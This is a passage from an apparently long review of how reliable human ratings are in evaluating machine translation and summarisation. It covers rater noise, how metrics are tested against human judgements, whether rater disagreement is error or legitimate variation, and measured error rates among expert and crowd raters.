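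The error rates are low partly because many pairs contain one system that is obviously better. Wei and Jia report that human evaluation was nearly as bad as flipping a coin for the closest pairs. The bootstrap also measures only how stable the verdict is. If WMT's raters as a group preferred the worse of two systems, nearly every sample would show the same preference, and the method would count that preference as correct.

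Automatic metrics have little random error, because they can score thousands of outputs at almost no cost, but they may consistently score the wrong system higher. This fixed error can still be smaller than the random error of a small human evaluation. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a human one, was as accurate as a human evaluation with about 600 ordinary ratings per system, or 300 from the perfect annotator. After they corrected for noise in the human verdicts and for the limited size of the test sets, BERTScore scored the wrong system higher in about 8.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 12.7 per cent for BLEU.

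At WMT in 2020, most metrics may have been more accurate than the human evaluation of one pair of systems. That evaluation disagreed with them, but a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. In summarisation, however, no metric came close to the experts' accuracy, no matter how few expert ratings Wei and Jia used.

The equivalence to 600 ratings applies to the raters, systems and metrics of 2016 to 2019. Better metrics would be worth more ratings. The same metrics would also be worth more if the systems were closer in quality and the metrics still ranked them correctly, because people need more ratings to separate similar systems.

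### Measuring a metric against noisy ratings

When researchers test a metric by checking how often it picks the same winner as people, some of the disagreements are the people's mistakes. Suppose that for a given pair of systems the human evaluation picks the wrong winner with probability e, and the metric picks the right one with probability q. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

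measured accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

A metric that is always right has q = 1 and scores 1 − e. If the human evaluation is wrong 10 per cent of the time, that metric appears only 90 per cent accurate, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time appears 74 per cent accurate. A metric that guesses at random scores 50 per cent however noisy the ratings are.

In the WMT data, the ceiling on measured accuracy is therefore about 95.3 per cent. Wei and Jia recommend publishing this ceiling alongside the metrics' results to show how much room for improvement remains. They found that noise had much less effect on the metrics they tested. Noise in the human verdicts contributed only 0.3 percentage points of BERTScore's 10.2 per cent measured error. The pairs that people found hard to separate were mostly hard for BERTScore too, and noise makes little difference to the measured error of a metric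 that is close to guessing on those pairs.

The ceiling is far lower when researchers compare a metric with ratings of single outputs. If a metric gave every output its true score, its correlation with single ratings would equal the perfect annotator's standard deviation divided by that of an ordinary rating. From the figures in the first table, this ratio is 0.67 for WMT in 2019 and 0.91 for SummEval's experts. A correlation of 0.6 on the WMT data would look mediocre but be close to the highest possible.

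One way to reduce the problem is to stop treating every human verdict as certain. In *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) proposed Soft Pairwise Accuracy, which WMT adopted that year to test how well metrics rank systems. For each pair of systems, they calculate one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. A p-value is close to 0 if system A is clearly better, close to 1 if B is, and 0.5 if the ratings or scores can't separate them. The metric's score for the pair is 1 minus the gap between the two p-values. If the human ratings slightly favour A (0.45) and the metric's scores slightly favour B (0.55), the metric gets 0.9, while ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 0.

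With this measure, Thompson and colleagues found 31 per cent more statistically significant differences between metrics. But the p-values come from randomly swapping the two systems' scores, so they reflect chance variation in the sample and not any bias the raters share.

The best machine translation metrics may now score too close to the ceiling for researchers to compare them reliably. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) treated one set of MQM ratings as the truth and tested both metrics and other groups of raters against it. On the 2022 English–German data, two other groups of MQM raters scored 94.5 and 92.6 per cent on Soft Pairwise Accuracy. The metric MetricX-23-QE-XXL scored 94.9 per cent, a statistical tie with both. Metrics often beat the human raters at ranking individual translations.

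Proietti and colleagues think it is too early to claim that metrics evaluate as well as people. A metric may score high only because it fits the habits of the particular raters whose scores are treated as correct. Such a metric can even exceed the ceiling in the formula above, because its errors are correlated with theirs. WMT (2026) still ranks metrics by how well their scores correlate with human ESA scores.

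Researchers can also use a metric to reduce the number of human ratings they need, which was the original purpose of the variance split. Chaganty and colleagues combined a metric with human ratings so that the expected result equals the human average, even if the metric is biased. This reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7 to 13 per cent, partly because their metrics were weak and partly because of rater noise. When σ_a² equals σ_f², as it did for the overall quality of summaries, even a perfect metric could only halve the number of ratings.

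Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to differences between translation systems. They take an automatic metric's average score difference on many unrated sentences and correct it using a smaller set that people have rated. The share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36 per cent. In one test with a metric based on a large language model, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the human value about 30 per cent of the time without the correction and nearly 95 per cent of the time with it. Gao and colleagues call their estimates "provably unbiased", but this is relative to the average human rating, and they do not model disagreement between raters as a separate source of variance.

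### Independent and unbiased raters

All of these calculations rest on two assumptions about raters, one of which is that their ratings are independent. Chaganty and colleagues say in a footnote that this "isn't quite true in practice", because they did not control who rated their data. A strict rater who scores 200 outputs lowers all 200 scores, so researchers learn less from those ratings than they would from 200 ratings by 200 people.

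*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness. One model's answers followed the human ratings, and the other's were the same with a fraction randomly changed. In the toxicity data, comments came in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. The simulation needed 500 ratings to show a significant difference in accuracy when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch together. People may differ more about toxicity than about translation errors, so the effect could be smaller in translation. Where the effect is large, adding items is not enough. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of emojis chosen by language models, calculated that with three annotators no number of sentences would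 reach its reliability target.

The other assumption, that raters are unbiased, matters more to the argument because collecting more ratings does not remove an error that favours one system. Wei and Jia state that they assume unbiased ratings and that the "true" ranking depends on how researchers collect them. In an earlier WMT contest, for example, asking raters about grammar produced a different ranking from asking about meaning. They also note that SummEval's experts and crowd workers agreed little about which systems were better. Each group has its own true ranking under Wei and Jia's definition, so collecting more ratings from both would only make their disagreement clearer.

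Wei and Jia assume that WMT's crowd workers are unbiased, and note that Freitag and colleagues instead assume this of professionals. The choice changes the explanation for why metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd did. More crowd ratings would have brought the crowd's ranking closer to the professionals' if the crowd's errors were random, but if crowd workers consistently missed faults that professionals noticed, more ratings would have made the wrong ranking look more reliable.

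## The case that disagreement is difference of judgement, not error

Averaging over many ratings helps if raters are all trying to measure the same thing and sometimes make errors. Some researchers doubt that this describes human evaluation. If one reader finds a sentence elegant and another finds it stiff, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and the average of their scores isn't closer to the truth than either score.

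### Disagreements that better guidelines did not remove

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, came to this view while trying to write guidelines for rating computer-generated questions. Systems for this task take a paragraph and generate a question that the paragraph answers, for instance to test a student. Raters judged whether each question was grammatical, comprehensible and fluent, and scored its pertinence to the paragraph from 0 to 3. People had written nearly all of the questions, though the researchers scrambled the words in some.

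Amidei and colleagues revised the guidelines over three pilot rounds with four raters, then had seven raters judge ten more questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the last round, kappa was still below 0.67, which many researchers treat as the minimum for usable data, on every criterion, and it was as low as 0.11 on one. Over all 100 questions, they counted 55 disagreements about language and 78 about pertinence, and sorted the causes into five groups.

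| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Style and taste | Some British raters found "first published in what city?" awkward and would have written "which city" |
| Background knowledge | The scrambled question "How many Time incarnations can a Lord have?" made sense only to raters who knew *Doctor Who* |
| Personal assumptions | "Which team finished the regular season?" seemed meaningless to raters who assumed that every team finishes it |
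| Common-sense inference | A paragraph gave Paris as the place where a Bible was printed, and one rater denied that this answered where it was published |
| Attention to detail | Some raters did not notice that a question about the Palace of the Four Winds called it the "Palace of Four Windows" |

Amidei and colleagues think that no guidelines can remove these causes, and that trying too hard to remove them is harmful. They cite a study of word meanings in which merging similar senses, from an average of 7.6 per noun to 4, raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.86. Agreement rose because the raters had fewer distinctions to make, not because they had become more careful. It would rise in much the same way if guidelines required raters to mark "which city" correct and "what city" wrong. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that avoid a phrasing many people use, and the text would become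 less natural as the agreement score improved. Amidei and colleagues therefore suggest setting an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one, and treating scores above the upper limit as a sign that the guidelines may be too restrictive.

This argument works well for "which" and "what", but not for the Palace of Four Windows rating, which nobody would defend after rereading the question. Gaps in knowledge are also easier to remove than the paper suggests. One disagreement arose partly because some raters didn't know that microbes are microorganisms, which a biology teacher would have known.

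The paper also relies on an experiment by Sampson and Babarczy, in which two experts disagreed about the grammar of English sentences despite having a 449-page annotation scheme. But Sampson and Babarczy concluded that the difficulty of following a well-defined scheme limited agreement more than the difficulty of defining one. An expert who fails to follow a clear rule has made an error, so the experiment is at least as much evidence of expert error as of the variety of language.

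### Correlation beside agreement

A year later, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed 135 papers with human evaluations from a decade of conferences on text generation. Only 24 reported agreement scores, and most of those scores were too low by the usual standards. Amidei and colleagues argue against throwing such data away and suggest also reporting correlation, which measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. A strict rater and a lenient one may seldom give the same score but still rank the outputs in the same order.

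Their best example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Kappa was only 0.52, but Goodman and Kruskal's Gamma, a measure of correlation, was 0.98. Gamma is calculated from the pairs of items to which each rater gave two different scores. It compares how many of those pairs the raters put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.98 means they agreed on the order of about 99 in 100 of those pairs. When the experts disagreed, the second regularly scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

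Careless raters would not produce such an orderly pattern, so most of the disagreement here probably came from different standards. But the pattern doesn't show whose standard was right. An expert who regularly notices more faults than a colleague will also look stricter. Gamma can also be misleading in small samples. In the pilot study of questions, three native speakers had a perfect Gamma of 1 for fluency but a kappa below 0.4. With yes-or-no ratings, two raters get a Gamma of 1 whenever one accepts everything the other accepts, which can easily happen with ten questions.

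### Variation as a general position

Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that two views can't both hold. Assuming a single correct answer makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". Majority voting hides this difference, so Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's labels and test systems against the full spread of answers.

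Many disagreements in chatbot ratings could be differences of judgement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that common reasons people preferred different answers to the same request were the format of the answer, personal taste, and whether the chatbot should have refused. A reader who wants a short answer and one who wants a thorough one can both be right about which answer serves them better.

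Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) make the broadest recent case in *Position*, arguing that people construct every "ground truth" through choices about whom to ask, which categories to offer and how to settle doubtful cases. They reject the idea of the expert as an oracle, pointing out that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset based on a field guide. Its makers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", and later users cannot tell which species those were.

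Högberg and colleagues are right that a different choice would have given different labels, but each of those mushrooms is either poisonous or not, whatever the dataset calls it. Likewise, a radiologist who reads the same scan as healthy in March and cancerous in April must have been wrong once. The changed reading is evidence of error rather than of several correct answers, and it is a good reason not to treat experts as infallible.

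None of these authors claims that all disagreement is legitimate. Plank treats slips of attention as errors and describes separating them from real variation as an open challenge. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and includes errors among the causes that come from annotators. How much disagreement the position covers therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a mistake from a difference of opinion.

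### Two disagreements about one sentence

Suppose a newspaper reports that a town council approved a new bridge in May 2019. A system summarises the article as "The council gave its approval to the building of the bridge in May 2018." Two raters, Anna and Ben, score the summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for style.

Anna doesn't notice that the year is wrong and gives 5 for accuracy, while Ben notices and gives 3. Ben also finds "gave its approval to the building of" awkward and gives 3 for style, while Anna thinks it is ordinary newspaper English and gives 5. Both disagreements are recorded as a 5 and a 3, but Anna made a mistake about the year, while the dispute about the phrase may have no right answer.

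### Asking the same rater again

If a rating reflects a considered opinion, the rater should give a similar one when rating the same text again, whereas a slip may not recur. Amidei et al. (2018) accept that raters will differ from one another but expect each rater to be consistent. Researchers rarely check whether raters are consistent in this way. Abercrombie et al. (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, more than half of them about machine translation.

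They then ran their own test with 16 crowd workers, who labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. The workers decided whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora).

| Task | Two workers gave the same label | One worker repeated the label |
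|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

The workers contradicted themselves on about 26 per cent of labels and disagreed with one another on about 33 per cent. If they had held firm but different opinions, they would have repeated their own labels far more often than they matched other people's. Stable differences between people therefore seem to account for only a small part of the disagreement, even about offensive language, where one would expect opinions to matter most.

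The 26 per cent figure is probably not typical of ordinary data, because Abercrombie et al. chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. A changed answer is also not always a mistake, since a worker who sees two reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence may pick one in the first round and the other in the second.

Abercrombie et al. hoped to separate these cases by combining the two measures. They expected items on which workers disagreed with each other but not with themselves to be matters of opinion, and items on which workers also disagreed with themselves to be ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The researchers often disagreed, with agreement scores between 0.02 and 0.47, and the categories they settled on did not explain the workers' behaviour. *Consistency is Key* acknowledges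 that the experiment failed to validate the theory.

Experts may be more consistent than crowd workers, and a recent study of audio descriptions gives some idea of how much. Audio descriptions are spoken accounts of what is happening on screen, for blind and partially sighted viewers. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had one professional describer for German and one for Italian rate descriptions written by people and by two AI systems. The raters gave each description one to five stars and marked its faults using a set of 24 tags. Each rater saw 90 of the descriptions twice.

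The star ratings were quite stable, with a kappa of 0.72 for the Italian rater and 0.80 for the German one. The choice of fault tags was less stable. Rios and colleagues measured the overlap between a rater's two sets of tags by dividing the number of tags used both times by the number used at least once. A rater who first marks "wrong action" and "missing name", and later "wrong action" and "ungrammatical", scores one third. The averages were 0.53 for Italian and 0.56 for German. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they show that an expert can repeat an overall rating while giving partly different reasons for it.

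The Italian rater marked two kinds of factual fault less consistently than ungrammatical or awkward language, even though the film clip shows whether a man walked or ran. The repeat kappa was 0.26 for a wrong action and 0.28 for a wrong character, compared with 0.56 for ungrammatical or awkward language. The German rater's scores for the same two factual tags were 0.45 and 0.32. The published figures imply that the German rater marked a wrong action 21 times in the first pass and 12 times in the second, with only nine cases in common. In the other cases, the rater may have noticed the fault only once, or noticed it both times but used a neighbouring tag, such as "misattributed action", in one pass. The counts are small, and the German rater was more consistent on another factual tag, "wrong object", with a kappa of 0.63.

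In the bridge example, Anna might notice the wrong year when she sees the summary again, and her changed score would reveal the slip. Ben would probably mark the phrase as awkward again. But Anna could also miss the year twice, especially if she never compares dates with the article. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a consistent but mistaken annotator who, lacking medical knowledge, twice labels as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures.

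The same problem affects methods that look for consistency without asking annotators to label the same item twice. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats an annotator's votes as most likely to be inconsistent when they are unusual for that annotator. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. If all the members of a group misunderstand the instructions in the same way, their mistake will look like a real difference in perspective.

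### Asking raters to explain

An explanation can show whether a rating is based on a misreading. The German audio describer gave one star to 32 samples that contained translated dialogue, explaining that they were not bad in quality but were not audio descriptions. Rios and colleagues removed these samples from the results. Without the explanation, they might have taken the ratings for harsh judgements of the text.

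Weber-Genzel and colleagues turned this into a formal test by having four annotators explain their labels and later judge the explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them. The annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another, so they were not judging generated text. They wrote 1,933 explanations for 500 pairs of sentences.

In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators stood by 89 per cent of the explanations they gave for their labels. The study reports self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items (37.6 per cent), but only 129 of the 878 labels were errors under its strict rule, which counts a label as an error only if no explanation for it survives. The 188 items must therefore include some where an annotator rejected one explanation but the label survived because of another. The researchers had also chosen sentence pairs that earlier annotators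 had disagreed about, so mistakes may be less common in other data.

When annotators reviewed their own work, removing what they rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. Mistakes had therefore caused part of the disagreement. But the items still had 1.5 accepted labels on average, down from about 1.8, so most of the variety remained after the annotators' own review. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the other annotators decided which explanations to keep, although removing labels that the majority rejects would likely raise agreement whether or not the majority is right.

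One item paired a sentence pricing newspaper preprints at "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. The annotator later rejected this explanation, since a low minimum price does not determine the maximum, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The study counts the label as an error because the annotator who gave it did not stand by it, and would otherwise have counted it as legitimate variation.

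Chew and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that the number of errors people identify in their own work depends heavily on how strict they are with themselves. In their model, a typical annotator rejected about 7 per cent of their own explanations, while one who was a standard deviation above the average rejected about 21 per cent. When the model covered everyone's judgements of everyone's explanations, it made a large difference who was judging an explanation and little difference who had written it. The gap in rejection rates therefore may not mean that some annotators had made three times as many mistakes.

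The reanalysis also supports the view that some variation is legitimate. Annotators departed from the majority most often on ambiguous items, yet they were less likely to reject their own answers on those items. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more readily than other pairs did. Chew and colleagues call this evidence for differing interpretations but not proof, because two annotators may agree consistently if they share a bad habit, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences.

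Explanations can also reveal differences that don't show in the labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13 per cent of its data, annotators who chose the same label understood the text differently.

For the bridge summary, Ben could explain that "approved the bridge" means the same thing in fewer words, and Anna could reply that newspapers often use the longer form. Both would stand by their explanations after a second reading. Anna might explain her accuracy score by saying "All the details match the article", but she would withdraw that if she checked the date. If she judged the explanation only by whether it sounded reasonable, she would probably accept it again.

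### Checking against the facts

The article gives 2019 and the summary gives 2018, so Anna's 5 for accuracy is wrong. It would still be wrong if nine out of ten raters had given a 5 and would defend it. Comparing each claim with a source can reveal mistakes that raters share, which repeated ratings and sincere explanations can't do reliably. Thomson and Reiter took this approach with computer-written basketball reports. However, somebody has to check every claim, and the checker can overlook mistakes too.

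Raters can also agree that a summary contains a factual fault and still disagree about how serious it is. Anna might admit that the year is wrong and still give the summary a 4, because most readers only want to know that the town is getting a bridge. Ben might keep his 3 because a historian could copy the wrong date. How serious the fault is depends on the reader each rater has in mind, as it did with the translation "sober stomach".

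Some of the questions in Amidei and colleagues' 2018 study fall between fact and opinion. One paragraph reported that the Australian state of Victoria had produced 270,000 tonnes of tomatoes "last year", and the question was "How many tonnes of tomatoes does Victoria produce?". Some raters called the question pertinent, but others did not, because one year's harvest isn't necessarily the usual amount. Amidei and colleagues attribute the first judgement to a lapse of attention, but a rater could notice "last year" and still find the answer good enough. A guideline could settle the matter by specifying how much readers may infer, without making anyone's language less natural.

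No source can settle whether "gave its approval to the building of" is awkward. A newspaper's style guide could forbid the phrase, and a rater using that guide would then be wrong to accept it, but the guide would only replace the raters' taste with the editor's. The case for legitimate disagreement is strong here, and an average score describes how a group of readers reacts but doesn't show that any of them erred.

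The case is much weaker for factual accuracy, where checking the source can show that a rating is wrong, however consistent or sincere it was. Expert ratings of translations involve both taste and accuracy, since the same professional marks awkward phrases and reversed meanings. A translator who dislikes "sober stomach" more than a colleague does may simply have different taste, but one who overlooks the missing "not" in the doctor's advice has made a mistake, even if every colleague overlooks it too.

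## How often trained raters make mistakes

Researchers rarely have a list of correct ratings to check an expert against. Instead, they can ask the expert to review the ratings, or ask a second expert to rate the same texts and count the differences. An expert who changes a rating has probably made a mistake, though possibly in the review rather than the original rating.

### Translators review finished ratings

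The most direct evidence comes from professional translators who reviewed completed MQM ratings. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google used news translations from WMT's 2023 data, with 13 German versions of each of 100 English segments and 16 English versions of each of 247 Chinese segments. Three translators marked the faults in every version. Then one of the three reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Reviewers could delete a mark, change its position, category or severity, or add new marks. They weren't told whose marks they were reviewing.

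The table shows what reviewers did for every 100 faults already marked, averaged over reviewers.

| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| Changed | 7.8 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Kept as they were | 81.3 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 67.3 |
| Added | 30.1 | 41.0 | 59.2 | 54.6 |

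Even when translators reviewed their own work, they added three or four marks for every one they deleted. Riley and colleagues conclude that a main benefit of a second pass is finding faults that raters missed the first time.

These figures give a rough miss rate if the reviewed version is taken as correct. In English–German, 100 original marks became about 131 after review, of which 90 were old and 41 new, so the first pass found 69 per cent of the final list and missed 31 per cent. In Chinese–English, the first pass missed about 25 per cent. By the same standard, about one in ten of the original marks was a false alarm. These rates are inferred, because the study measured only how often translators changed their minds, and nobody has the full list of real faults. Translators who miss a quarter of the faults on one pass presumably miss some on the next.

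Translators deleted at least twice as many of a colleague's marks as of their own. Some of the extra deletions must reflect different views of what counts as a fault. But people may also be less likely to notice their own mistakes, so we can't tell from the gap exactly how much is due to differences in judgement and how much to error.

### Missed faults or a lower threshold?

A second look could also make translators pickier. A translator who noticed a clumsy phrase the first time and let it pass might mark it on review, and it would count as an added fault even though the translator hadn't overlooked it. Knowing how severe the added faults were would help to settle the matter, but Riley and colleagues don't report this. Severity also makes a large difference to the scores, since 41 added minor faults are worth 41 points and 41 major ones are worth 205.

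Another part of the experiment offers a partial check. Translators also reviewed marks made by two automatic systems. For every 100 faults the systems marked, translators working from scratch had marked 270. The reviewers deleted 25 to 29 of every 100 automatic marks and added 174 in Chinese–English and 202 in English–German. This left about 245 and 277, close to the number marked from scratch.

These reviewers had rated the same translations before. If seeing a translation again simply made people pickier, they should have ended with clearly more than 270. The comparison is rough, because the percentages are averages over reviewers and the automatic systems did not rate the human translations. It also doesn't rule out that people feel they ought to add something when they review a list that already looks complete.

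Review also increased agreement between raters. Riley and colleagues compared the translator who had reviewed their own marks with the two who had reviewed each other's, so no one was compared with a rater whose marks they had seen. They measured how often the two sides ranked a pair of translations the same way (or both called them equal), and how much their marked passages overlapped, where 1 is a perfect match.

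| | Before review | After both sides reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Same order, Chinese–English | 53–54% | 57% |
| Same order, English–German | 57–58% | 65–66% |
| Overlap of marked text, Chinese–English | 0.31–0.32 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Overlap of marked text, English–German | 0.32–0.35 | 0.38–0.39 |

Some of the gain in overlap could be due to chance, because raters who mark more text will overlap more even if they are no more accurate. Two people who each highlight a random tenth of a text will match on about a tenth of what they highlight, and if each highlights a random fifth, they will match on about a fifth.

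The gain in ordering is harder to explain this way, because careless extra marks would tend to reduce agreement between the two sides. The gain suggests that the new marks reflect real features of the translations, but those features could be minor. If both sides began marking slightly awkward phrases and chose the same ones, they would agree more often without having corrected any oversights.

Under the MQM guidelines, raters are supposed to mark minor faults too, so a translator who sees one and lets it pass has departed from the guidelines as much as one who overlooks it. A reviewer's additions would be new errors only if they expressed personal taste. The rates of 25 and 31 per cent are therefore reasonable estimates of how many faults professionals leave unmarked, but they don't show how many of those faults they failed to see.

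Riley and colleagues also used the reviewed human marks as a standard for judging other ratings. Translators who started from automatic marks came closer to that standard than translators who started without any marks, in every comparison but one, which was a tie. They also took 12 per cent less time for Chinese–English and 2 per cent less for English–German.

### Planted faults

To test whether reviewers trust existing marks too much, Riley and colleagues added false ones. They took one document in each language pair and, in every segment of every translation, picked one or two words that none of the three raters had marked. They marked these words as major errors with a random category and mixed the false marks in with the real ones.

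On average, reviewers left 12.8 per cent of the planted faults unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8 per cent in English–German. They kept another 4 to 5 per cent in altered form. Reviewers differed widely. The median reviewer left 8.8 per cent unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5 per cent in English–German, but one English–German reviewer left 78.8 per cent.

These are very nearly measured error rates. A planted mark may occasionally have landed on a real fault that all three raters had missed, but its random label would seldom have described that fault correctly. However, accepting someone else's false mark is a different mistake from inventing one, and two documents are a small sample. The result is better evidence of how much reviewers can differ than of the typical error rate.

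### Checking facts in basketball reports

Deciding whether a basketball player scored 18 points doesn't require subjective judgment. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had three people mark and correct every factual error in 21 computer-written match reports averaging about 290 words. In one example text, the Memphis Grizzlies outscore the Phoenix Suns 59–42 in the first half, but the Suns actually led 52–46.

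The three raters were online workers rather than professionals, but Thomson and Reiter had screened them carefully and paid them about $20 an hour. All three regularly watched or played basketball. Of the 18 people who took the qualifying test, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work. A rater could miss up to 30 per cent of the known errors and still pass.

The reports contained 418 faults. For 397 of them, at least two raters agreed on the type of fault, and in 103 of these cases (26 per cent) the third rater had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at such cases and found that in most of them the rater had missed a real fault. Wrong numbers and names, which leave little room for opinion, accounted for 63 of the 103.

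The 26 per cent is the share of faults that one of three people left unmarked, so the miss rate for a single rater is lower. Suppose that every rater misses a share m of the faults, independently of the others. Among faults that at least two raters mark, the share with one rater missing is then

3m / (1 + 2m)

Setting this equal to 0.26 gives an m of about 10 per cent. Some of the 103 cases may not have been misses, which would make this estimate too high. Any difficult faults that two or all three raters missed were not counted, which would make it too low.

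Some of the other disagreements came from ambiguous terms rather than carelessness. In a pilot round, raters disagreed about a sentence on the "frontcourt" because some took the word to mean three players and others two. Some raters also broke the guidelines by marking a wrong score such as "30-20" as one error instead of marking each wrong number separately. Thomson and Reiter corrected these breaches before counting disagreements, so the published figures exclude a kind of rater error that other studies would include.

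The missed facts are the best-established mistakes by trained raters in any of these studies, even though Thomson and Reiter don't say exactly how many they confirmed. Raters may well make more mistakes when judging translations, because looking up a score in a table is easier than noticing that a fluent sentence has lost a small part of the original's meaning.

### Summaries rated in two rounds

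In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked experts to rate summaries twice, but the study's design makes errors hard to count. Three people who had written academic papers or a thesis on summarisation rated computer-written summaries of 100 news articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5, separately for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

After the first round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the experts, lower than the 0.49 for crowd workers who had scored the same summaries. After the second round, the experts' alpha was 0.71, which means their disagreement relative to chance had fallen by about half.

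In the second round, experts looked only at scores that differed by more than two points. If two experts' scores were within a point of each other and the third expert's was far away, the third expert rechecked their score. The experts could see one another's scores and discuss disputed cases. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the average, and say they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

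Suppose three experts score a summary 5, 4 and 1 for consistency. In a second round, the third expert rechecks the summary, sees the other two scores and changes the 1 to a 4. This raises agreement, and it also raises accuracy if the 1 was a slip. But if the third expert was the only one to notice a wrong date, the change replaces a correct rating with a mistake. Nobody rechecks a summary that all three experts scored 5, even if they all overlooked the same fault.

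The first round of SummEval's expert ratings probably contained many mistakes, since experts who understand a five-point scale should not often be three or four points apart. But Fabbri and colleagues don't report how many scores the experts changed or why, so SummEval provides no error rate. Wei and Jia's low estimate of the noise in these expert ratings is probably based on the second-round scores. If so, it measures the noise in ratings that the experts had already adjusted to one another.

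Later work has used similar procedures. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three master's students with experience in the field rated 416 summaries of product reviews, then reconsidered and discussed any score that differed from another rater's by at least two points. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 between two rounds, which the paper presents as validation of its rating scheme. A rise in agreement alone can't validate the scheme, for the same reason as in SummEval.

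### Translators with more time

Raters probably miss some faults because they lack time. Popov and colleagues' in-house raters marked five times as many faults as WMT's raters. The team also recruited 13 professional translators through editing tests and interviews. Using a new protocol called RATE, these translators graded each fault from 1 to 5 and scored accuracy and fluency separately. They rated eight Russian translations of each of 497 English segments, seven by machines and one by a human.

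| Raters and protocol | Median time per segment | Faults per segment | Major faults per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house raters, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

A higher threshold for marking faults can't easily explain why WMT's raters marked so few. Raters who ignored trivial faults would still mark serious ones, but WMT's raters marked only about an eighth as many major faults as the others did. If they had reserved "major" for worse cases, they should have marked more minor faults, but they marked only 0.43 per segment.

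The professionals' marks covered 90 per cent of what WMT's raters had marked, while the WMT raters' marks covered 21 per cent of what the professionals had marked. Taken at face value, this means WMT's raters missed about four faults in five. The 90 per cent somewhat overstates the professionals' coverage, because the overlap measure counts a segment as fully covered if WMT's raters marked nothing in it. If WMT's raters had marked nothing in half of the segments, the professionals would have matched only about 80 per cent of the marks in the other half.

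The two slower groups also disagreed about where the faults were. The professionals' marks covered 65 per cent of the in-house raters' marks, and the in-house raters' marks covered 52 per cent of the professionals' marks. Two in-house raters with the same training and instructions overlapped by only 59 per cent. If there is a single correct list of faults, then wherever two raters differ, at least one is wrong, but nobody checked which.

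The rate of four in five is an inference that depends on the professionals' list being correct. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the quality of such ratings objectively, and that the professionals had a different protocol as well as different qualifications. The two ESA groups used nearly the same protocol, so the comparison between them is cleaner. It also suggests that WMT's raters missed a large share of the faults, though the exact share is unknown.

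### Disagreement across seventy language pairs

The broadest survey of agreement between professional raters comes from Apple. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), two raters independently marked the errors in each translation under MQM, across 70 language pairs. Most of the texts were multi-paragraph web passages. Alpha for the overall scores was below 0.667 in nearly all of the pairs, with exceptions that included Russian–English and Chinese–English.

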